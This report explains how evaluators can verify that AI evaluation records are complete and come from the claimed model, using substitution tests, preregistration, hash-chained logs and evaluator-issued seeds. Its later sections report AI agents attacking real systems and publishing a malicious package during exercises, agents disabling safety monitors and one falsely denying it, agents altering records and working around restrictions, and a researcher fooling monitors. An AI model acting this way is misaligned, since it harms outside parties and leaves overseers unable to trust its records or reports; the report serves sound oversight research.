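Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put identity questions to several open-weight models 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but when asked directly about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt saying they were Llama, made by Meta, usually changed even the name they gave.

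Most serious tests compare large numbers of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the basic method. The auditor sends the same prompts, at the same settings, to the API and to a reference copy of the model it trusts. The null hypothesis is that, for each prompt, both produce every possible answer with the same probability.

To measure the distance between the two sets of answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let S be the average count for two answers to the same prompt. The distance, a form of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

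D = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API).

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute D each time. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

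Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had quantised or watermarked (adjusted so that the provider can later recognise its own text). They used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, giving 250 answers from each side of the comparison. The test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials, but did so much less often when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights.

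In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies sold access to Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so they had a good reference. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model. Eleven of the 31 failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The test can't distinguish between a model that was quantised, set up badly or swapped for another. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. They disclose this in the paper and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

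Cai and colleagues studied providers that try to avoid detection. When a provider answered 20% of requests with an 8-bit version of the model and the rest with the original, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than chance at separating quantised models from the originals. Benchmarks also helped little, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% after quantisation.

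### Wrong model or wrong settings

Substitution is common among unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these "shadow APIs" in use in 187 academic papers, and audited 24 endpoints from three of them. They mainly used a fingerprinting method, which matches each endpoint to the known model whose answers to a few specially written queries are most similar. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more were suspiciously far from the official model.

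Zhang and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on endpoints where they knew the true model. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.7% and wrongly flagged 4.7%.

The most worrying result for safety evaluators is that all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the model's fingerprint but answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own API. Under one jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training), the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions about 0.67. An evaluator using one of these services could have seen the fingerprint match and still understated the official model's risk. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch doesn't prove intent.

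### The tests of 2026

Newer tests catch complete substitution cheaply. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model by asking it to pick something at random, such as a number or a colour. Models pick some answers more often than others, and those answers differ from one model to the next. An audit sends five such prompts 50 times each. The paper tried this on 16 models, with each one standing in for each of the others. For the four claimed models examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 controls without substitution.

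Partial substitution is harder to detect. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run the claimed weights on their own machine and measure how unlikely each API answer is under that model. An honest change of temperature or system prompt shifts the scores of the whole batch, so they first adjust for that. A substitute model still leaves a few very unlikely answers, which the auditor counts. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. For each of 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. In the short-answer trials, a version of Gao and colleagues' test never caught the main substitutes at that rate. Neither did a rank-based test, which places each API answer among about 100 answers from a local copy (*DiFR*, 2025).

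But when the substitute was the claimed model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time on longer answers, even when that release generated a quarter of them. Such a substitution could happen if a configuration file pointed to the wrong checkpoint.

These tests can also flag honest services. Lu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test and two others flagged every audit of an honest service that had only switched off written reasoning. The method from *KBF* flagged 67.5% of honest audits under another permitted setting. More queries make false alarms more likely, because the settings cause a real difference that is easier to detect in a larger sample. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with a single reference configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

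One remedy is to sample the claimed model in every permitted configuration beforehand and flag a service only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. This method was tested on eight claimed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 97% of substitutes on average. The substitutes it missed were mostly blends of one model's weights with those of its predecessor.

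This audit is enough for a customer who wants to know whether a bill is fair. A safety evaluator needs a narrower check, because a system prompt that doesn't affect the price may greatly affect whether the model misbehaves. If the developer lists six permitted configurations and the audit passes, the evaluator knows that one of them fits, but not whether it is the one users will get.

### A provider that recognises the test

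All these figures depend on the assumption that the provider treats test queries like any others. Cai and colleagues describe an easy way to cheat, in which the provider checks incoming prompts against known benchmarks, sends any matches to the real model, and sends everything else to the cheap one. Lu and colleagues make this harder by using freshly generated coding tasks that look like ordinary traffic.

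Disguising the test requests is of little use in a pre-release evaluation, because they usually come from an account that the developer created for the evaluator, so the developer can recognise them without reading their content. After release, the evaluator can use an ordinary customer account instead. The evaluator also has reason to repeat the test, since Zhang and colleagues point out that passing in one period is not evidence about later requests.

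Small changes of precision also remain difficult to detect. Using the original weights, Lu and colleagues separated quantised models from permitted configurations almost perfectly, but Mei and colleagues' test failed to flag 4-bit endpoints when the answers were short. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes quantisation and serving software as untestable from outside, which is too pessimistic when the auditor has the original weights.

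### The missing reference copy

Nearly every test needs a copy of the claimed model that the auditor trusts. Gao et al. and Mei et al. used published weights, Miao et al. mostly used the developers' official APIs, and Lu et al. accept either. These references make sense when the suspect is a reseller. But when an evaluator tests an unreleased model, the developer's own claim is in doubt, and the developer holds the only copy. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes an audit that needs no reference, but the audit checks how much reasoning a provider supplies, not which weights it runs.

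An evaluator with no independent reference can still test whether the model has changed, because, as Gao and colleagues note, earlier answers from the same API can serve as the reference. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method cheap enough to repeat often. It uses prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two next tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model visibly shifts its answers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that relies only on text output.

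Consistency tests suit the second question, whether the developer deployed the model it submitted. An evaluator could save a few hundred answers during the evaluation and repeat the prompts after release. This would probably have exposed the difference between the two Mavericks within a day. The developer would have to let the evaluator use the same system prompt and settings both times, because an innocent change to either could look like a new model.

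In the worked case the evaluator can't send any prompts, but the transcripts contain a sample of the tested model's replies. Suppose the 2,000 runs cover 25 tasks, with 80 runs of each. Every run of a task starts from the same prompt, so the evaluator has 80 first replies to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues needed only ten per prompt. Once the model is public, the evaluator can send it the same 25 prompts and compare its replies with those in the transcripts.

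A match would be good evidence that the transcripts came from something very close to the released model, but it wouldn't show that every transcript did. If the developer had replaced 20 bad runs with runs from a better-behaved model, those would make up 1% of the sample, and Mei and colleagues' test often misses even 5%. A match also wouldn't tie the outputs to one particular set of weights. The evaluator would need something other than queries to do that, such as hardware that attests to the weights it has loaded, or a way to check the outputs against weights the developer committed to in advance, either by recomputing them or by verifying a proof.

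## Are any runs missing from the record?

Even if every transcript comes from the right model, some runs may be missing. To judge whether the record is complete, the two sides have to agree beforehand which runs it should contain. In the worked case, these could be all the runs that the developer started with the claimed model on the agreed tasks between two dates, including runs that crashed or that staff stopped early.

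### Choosing a clean batch

Suppose the model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, and the runs are independent. The chance that a batch of 2,000 runs contains no misbehaviour is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. If the developer runs ten batches, the chance of getting at least one clean batch is 1 − (1 − 0.135)¹⁰, or about 77%. The developer can then hand over that batch and truthfully say that none of its 2,000 runs shows the misbehaviour.

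This selection also undermines the earlier bound of about one run in 670, which assumed a single batch, honestly reported. If the true rate were exactly one in 670, a single batch would come out clean 5% of the time, but at least one of ten batches would come out clean 40% of the time. An evaluator who knew that ten batches had been run but saw only a clean one would have to weaken the bound to about one run in 380 to regain 95% confidence. An evaluator who saw all ten would have 20,000 runs and could estimate the rate directly.

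Replacing individual bad runs takes far fewer runs than discarding whole batches. If one run in 1,000 is bad, the developer needs about 15,000 runs on average to get a clean batch of 2,000. But a typical batch has only two bad runs, which the developer could replace with two new ones.

Developers can select results without meaning to. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another trial takes seconds and costs pennies, while researchers have many defensible choices about prompts, settings, retries and which answers to exclude. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of such choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, depending on the combination. A developer who decides after each bad batch that the prompt was confusing,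 rewrites it, and reports only the last batch has chosen a prompt by its results, perhaps without noticing.

### The private variants of Llama 4

Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested many models on LMArena besides the customised Maverick that later caused a row. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on LMArena's main leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, in a single month, and another 16 on its vision leaderboard. They found that a few companies could test many variants at once and publish only the best score.

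A model's score depends on luck as well as quality, because only some users vote on it. The highest of several scores is therefore likely to be a lucky one. The paper's simulation is not a reliable measure of how large this effect is, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The live experiment is more useful. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

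LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said the two identical models had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test as many variants as LMArena had capacity for.

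LMArena is right about the simulation, and a gap of 17 points is well within the noise. But a company that publishes the higher of two scores is taking advantage of that noise, so the overlapping margins don't resolve the complaint. LMArena's better argument is that a model keeps receiving new votes after its release, which gradually reduce the effect of a lucky start. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

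The evaluator in the worked case has a fixed set of files and gets no new votes, but it could ask for a new batch. If the failure rate is one in 1,000, a new batch has a 13.5% chance of containing no failures, however many batches the developer discarded before.

### Registering the test in advance

Preregistration means telling the public or a third party, before collecting the data, what a study will do and report. In the worked case, the developer would register the checkpoint, the settings, the tasks, the number of runs, the definition of misbehaviour and the rule for handling crashes. Vaccaro's template also covers the exact prompts and the history of pilot tests. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know about the other fourteen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would add the failure rates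 the test is meant to detect and the criteria for the decision that depends on it.

AI developers seldom preregister their evaluations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those interpretations beforehand.

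Medicine has far more experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

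Twelve of those 25 trials did find a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so their researchers could have reported a success if they had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards. This is good evidence that registration removed an opportunity to select favourable outcomes, but it may not explain the whole fall. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift away from placebo comparisons as a cause, since the share of trials using placebos hardly changed, but approvals of new heart drugs were also declining at the time. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of trials after knee replacement, likewise found smaller effects in trials that had registered in advance, but those trials were also better conducted in other ways, so registration may not have been the cause.

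Researchers still change their plans after registering a study. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* that 130 of 389 registered trials had changed a main outcome by the time of publication. Those trials reported effects 16% larger on average than the others, although most of the gap disappeared when Chen and colleagues left out trials with multiple treatment groups. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had such a discrepancy. Some of those studies may have disclosed the change.

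Results also go missing altogether. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 64% of trials had registered in advance and only 44% had posted summary results on the registry within five years of completion. Registration at least lets outsiders know which results to ask for, but it does little unless someone asks for them.

An AI developer could also run ten batches, keep the clean one, and then register a protocol that describes it. Medical researchers mostly lack this option because a large trial takes years and needs thousands of patients, so they can't easily run one in secret first. To rule out secret runs before registration, the evaluator needs evidence that the reported runs came after it.

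### Committing to the model and the tasks

To commit to the materials at a known time, the developer hashes the weights, the harness, the task files and the grading instructions before the first run and sends the hashes to the evaluator, which records when they arrive. If the developer later hands over the task files, the evaluator can hash them and check that the hashes match. The evaluator usually can't check the weights this way because it never receives them.

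A hash hides the contents of a large, unpredictable file well, but someone could work out the contents of a short file by hashing likely candidates until one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it and reveal the string later. Evaluators can use the same method to commit to a secret set of tasks in advance, so the developer can later confirm that nobody swapped in harder ones.

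A developer could send ten commitments to ten different people, run ten batches, and later mention only the commitment for the batch with clean results. All commitments for a test should therefore go to the same evaluator or to one public register.

### Altering an entry in a hash chain

A hash chain extends this protection to a log that is still growing. SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0. Each entry is the run number followed by 0 if the run was clean or 1 if the model misbehaved, so "31" means the model misbehaved in run 3.

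Suppose the developer later changes 31 to 30.

| Run | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 190 | 20 | 190 |
| 3 | 31 | 270 | 30 | 269 |
| 4 | 40 | 642 | 40 | 625 |
| 5 | 50 | 994 | 50 | 705 |

An evaluator who already holds the final hash, 994, will see that the altered log gives 705. Deleting the third entry would give 805. Unlike SHA-256, the toy function is easy to cheat, since changing the fifth entry to 339 as well would bring the final hash back to 994.

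Deleting the fifth entry leaves a valid chain of four entries ending in 642. The evaluator can detect the deletion only if it has already received the fifth hash. If the developer sends one hash each evening, it can rewrite the whole day's log before sending that day's hash.

The harness should therefore write one entry when a run starts, before anyone knows the result, and another when it ends. It should send the evaluator each new hash immediately. If the developer then withholds a bad run, the log still shows that the run started.

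### Public logs

A simple hash chain is cumbersome for a large log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that proving one event belonged to a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain. The paper's own design needed 3 kilobytes.

The log uses a Merkle tree. The log keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification of an experimental internet protocol, gives an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the keeper supplies three hashes: one for the third entry, one covering the first two entries and one covering the last three. The evaluator hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with each of these in turn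 and checks that the final hash matches the published root. In a log of 2,000 entries, such a proof needs at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes.

The keeper can also prove that it has only added to the log. When the log in the example grows from four entries to seven, the old tree becomes the left half of the new one. The keeper gives the evaluator one hash covering the three new entries, and the evaluator combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries haven't changed.

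An evaluator who holds all 2,000 transcripts can hash them in order. A hash tree is useful if the developer keeps one log of all its evaluations, most of them confidential, because the developer can then prove that a run is in the log without revealing the others. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way for the log's keeper to prove that search results include every matching entry. The evaluator could ask for every run labelled with the test's name, but would still miss any run the developer had labelled differently.

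A dishonest keeper could show different logs to different people. Laurie and colleagues don't solve this, and say users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the hashes they receive, or that the keeper publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

Certificate Transparency describes public logs of certificates, the files that let a web browser confirm that it has reached the right site. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to reject any certificate that is not in a public log, which would force issuers to log them all, because a certificate is useless if nobody will accept it. An AI developer, however, benefits when nobody sees a failed evaluation run. If an evaluator refuses unlogged transcripts, the developer can log only the clean ones.

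Crosby and Wallach's design relies on the software to submit each event correctly. In the worked case, that software runs on the developer's machines. A public log can therefore prove that nobody has removed a recorded run, but not that the developer recorded every run. The same limit applies to anything else a developer might publish in such a log, including hardware attestations.

### Counting the runs another way

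To look for unrecorded runs, the evaluator needs a count from a source other than the transcripts. An embedded evaluator could compare the transcripts with the records of the job scheduler, which assigns work to machines, or with the inference server's request log. If the scheduler lists 2,020 jobs and the evaluator has 2,000 transcripts, the 20 jobs without transcripts need explaining. If matching every job takes too long, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1% without transcripts. The sample has to come from the scheduler's list, because sampling the transcripts can't reveal a missing one. However, the developer also controls the scheduler.

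*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a count that relies less on the developer. A device on the data centre's outside connections would hash all data passing through them, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre, but it doesn't directly prevent the work, and a developer hiding a failed run doesn't need to send the transcript out.

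*Compute accounting* looks for hidden work by adding up the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an inspector would verify a data centre's declared work, total the computing it used, and compare that total with what the chips could have done over the same period. If little capacity is left over, the operator can't have carried out a large forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job, so that a full set of receipts could show what the chips had not done.

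The totals are hard to get exactly right. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. An error of that size could hide an enormous number of evaluation runs. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights to produce each token, which takes about 200 billion operations. Generating the 100 million output tokens in a batch then takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, not counting those used to read prompts and tool results. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in two seconds at full speed, and could run nine hidden batches in 18 seconds.

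Outside measurements of electricity use are not nearly precise enough to detect 18 seconds of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a perfect power meter might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. When they let the inspector rerun the declared work and imposed other restrictions, it fell to 0.059 times that capacity, which would still leave room for about 85 minutes of hidden work a day at full speed.

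In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson had more success at recognising the type of work. A monitor trained on recordings of one chip's permitted work detected all 188 episodes of hidden training. It could fail without warning if the operator had secretly trained a model while the inspector was making those recordings. Even when it works, the monitor is unlikely to flag an undeclared evaluation batch, because such a batch is ordinary inference, which was part of the permitted work.

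Compute accounting is therefore much better suited to large training runs than to evaluations. It would be more useful for evaluations if the developer ran them on a few dedicated machines with just enough capacity to finish the 2,000 runs in the agreed time. Nine extra batches would then add nine times the agreed time, and the evaluator would notice the delay. But the developer could still run the extra batches on other machines.

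### Random seeds from the evaluator

The evaluator can avoid much of this detective work by supplying something that the developer can't know in advance. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. Here it would select the task, vary details such as file names, and set the random numbers that the server uses to choose tokens. The test would go as follows:

1. The developer registers the protocol and commits to the weights, harness and grader.
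2. The evaluator releases seeds for the first 100 runs.
3. The developer makes those runs and returns a hash of each transcript.
4. The evaluator releases the next 100 seeds only after receiving all 100 hashes.
5. At the end, the developer hands over the transcripts, and the evaluator checks them against the hashes and seeds.

If each run takes an hour and the developer does 100 at a time, the test lasts about 20 hours. Issuing the seeds one by one would extend it to nearly twelve weeks.

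When the evaluator issues the seeds, a clean batch of runs made before the test is useless because it contains the wrong tasks. The evaluator also knows how many runs to expect, so the developer can't discard a bad batch and start again without asking for more seeds. The developer can still practise with its own seeds and commit to the checkpoint that behaves best. That is fine if it releases the same checkpoint, because the evaluator's seeds then provide a fresh test.

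The developer could still rerun a single bad run with the same seed before returning its hash. If the computation repeats exactly, the rerun will produce the same bad result. But small numerical differences between machines can change a token, and a website may return a different page the second time. A developer with two bad runs in 2,000 might need only a few attempts to replace them both. The evaluator would have to recompute some of the outputs to check whether they follow from the seeds.

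Some seeds may never produce a transcript because of a crash or a lost file. The protocol should count those runs as possible misbehaviour, because otherwise the developer could hide a bad run by reporting it as a crash. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts were missing and the other 1,980 were clean, the evaluator could conclude only that the model misbehaved in at most 1% of runs.

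## Records written or handled by the model under test

An honest developer can hand over every run from the right model and still pass on a misleading record, because the model under test may have helped make it. The model writes its own reasoning and often a summary of what it did. Inside an AI company, it may also work as a coding agent with access to the software that runs and records tests. Since nobody can read millions of transcripts, the developer may have the same model, or a closely related one, read and grade them.

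A model that misstates its reasons makes the record less faithful, even if nobody alters the record afterward. A model that can edit the harness or the log store also threatens the record's integrity, and if it switches off a recorder, whatever happens next will be missing from the record. A model used as a grader can mislabel transcripts without altering them, and many people will see only the labels.

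### Reasons that did not drive the behaviour

The most detailed test of whether a model's stated reasons explain its actions came from an accident. In several hacking exercises in 2026, Anthropic told Claude models to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

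In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, accepted that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, after running experiments on the same transcripts, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the model believed from what the model wrote.

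One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, in its reasoning, the model clearly treated new evidence as real for only three actions, about 1% of the total. For 72% of its actions it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether they were real.

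A second experiment tested more directly whether the model attacked because it thought the internet was simulated. If so, weakening that belief should have made it less willing to attack. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, edited the preceding tool output so that the internet looked more real, and let the model continue many times. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation.

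The stated belief did have some effect, however. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model stopped when it was certain that the host was public but not when it was merely unsure, which is quite different from the account in its reasoning.

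Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, more than a thousand actions before it published, the figure was about 15%. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% normally). When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. An evaluator who interviews a model about a past run should therefore ask in several ways and treat the answers as weak evidence.

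None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and only weak evidence, from the model's internal activity, that some statements were more confident than its internal state. Part of the explanation may be that the model tends to continue what it is already doing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier. One weakness of the experiments is that a model resumed partway through a run may simply continue the bad behaviour already in the transcript.

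In another of the incidents, the model's stated reasons were more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often, so its stated assumption probably did affect its behaviour.

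A third model, an internal research prototype, stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic's July report treated this as an encouraging sign, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most continuations. An evaluator with only the original transcript would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

### What written reasoning is still good for

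METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more optimistic about reading a model's reasoning. METR found that the companies' most capable models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, because the way they were built kept them from carrying out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. That does not rule out accidental training, and Anthropic did accidentally expose some of its models' reasoning to the training score.

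METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitors supports the same conclusion. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have detected the plan almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

These findings fit the Mythos 5 experiments. A model that has to write down a long plan tends to reveal what it is doing, as Mythos 5 did when it discussed publishing the package, but it may still give a poor account of its reasons. Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide their actions, and the commands in the transcripts were enough to establish what had happened.

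The commands and results that the harness recorded are therefore better evidence than the model's reasoning around them. Even the developer's words in the transcript can be wrong, as the prompts about internet access were. The evaluator in the worked case has all 2,000 sets of commands and can check them for the given misbehaviour if it is an action. The files can't settle a claim about motive, such as that the model never intended to deceive. To test that claim, the evaluator would need to rerun the model from edited transcripts, which it can't do because it can't send the model prompts.

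Summaries are an even less direct record of events. Long runs often exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, usually written by the model. This is called compaction, and it happened twice in the Mythos 5 run. The share of answers acknowledging real-world harm fell from somewhere between 5% and 25% to almost zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. These changes suggest that what a summary keeps or omits can alter the model's later account of its situation.

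The obvious safeguard is to save the full text before compaction, store it separately from any summary, and give the evaluator both. In the worked case, each run is 50,000 tokens, which is long enough to make compaction a real possibility, so the evaluator should ask whether each file contains everything the model wrote or only what was left at the end of the run.

### Agents that changed the monitoring

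OpenAI disclosed two cases in October in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent silenced automatic alerts to the security team while carrying out a repair. The other removed a program's connection to a monitor while moving the program to a new system. Both considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The second agent falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

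OpenAI thinks this may have been "benign" over-persistence, with the agents too intent on finishing the job, but says it has no satisfying explanation. The motive matters much less for judging the record than for judging the model, because the record omits whatever happens after the monitor is turned off. A user who trusts the agent's report will think the monitoring is complete. If that user then answers an evaluator's questions for the developer, the developer will have made a false statement in good faith.

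In simulated case studies, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The agents were doing ordinary internal work, not running evaluations. Such simulations can show what a model might do if it had the access, but not how often it would do so in real use.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. These counts can't give a rate because nobody knows how many runs the incidents came from. METR drew the incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests, so the list includes only cases that somebody caught.

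Across such incidents, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. If this pattern holds, the records most at risk are those that determine whether the agent succeeds, such as test scores. An agent whose only job is to archive finished transcripts has less reason to change them, though it could still do so by mistake.

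Suppose the developer in the worked case had asked the model to repair the harness before the 2,000 runs. A careless repair could make the harness drop failed commands from the transcripts. Hashing the harness before the first run would detect only later changes, not this fault. Someone other than the model has to review the repair and test the harness with a few commands whose results are already known.

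The recorder should be outside the model's reach. In practice, a separate program passes commands and results between the model and its tools, saves a copy of each to a store that the model's account can't alter or delete, and runs under permissions that the model can't change. A second system should detect if the recorder stops working during a run. This protects the record only from the model, because the developer still owns both machines. Hardware that can attest to what it is running may also protect the record from the developer.

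Permissions protect logs from the model under test better than written instructions do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or limits in one of its own tools. The cases had minimal real-world effect, but a model that gets round a limit on what it may fetch could also get round a request to leave the logs alone. Scoring files need the same protection, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advises evaluators to prevent agents from editing them. For this reason, SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, typically restores its tests to their original state before scoring.

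### Months in an unread log

Anthropic's stored transcripts contained every step of the three Claude incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, but nobody had noticed them. Anthropic searched for such incidents only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It started reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions either.

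The search missed a fourth incident. It covered the runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and Anthropic used an AI agent to find those runs because there were so many. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The transcripts had gone unread for about seven months, including several weeks after the search.

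Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The process found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

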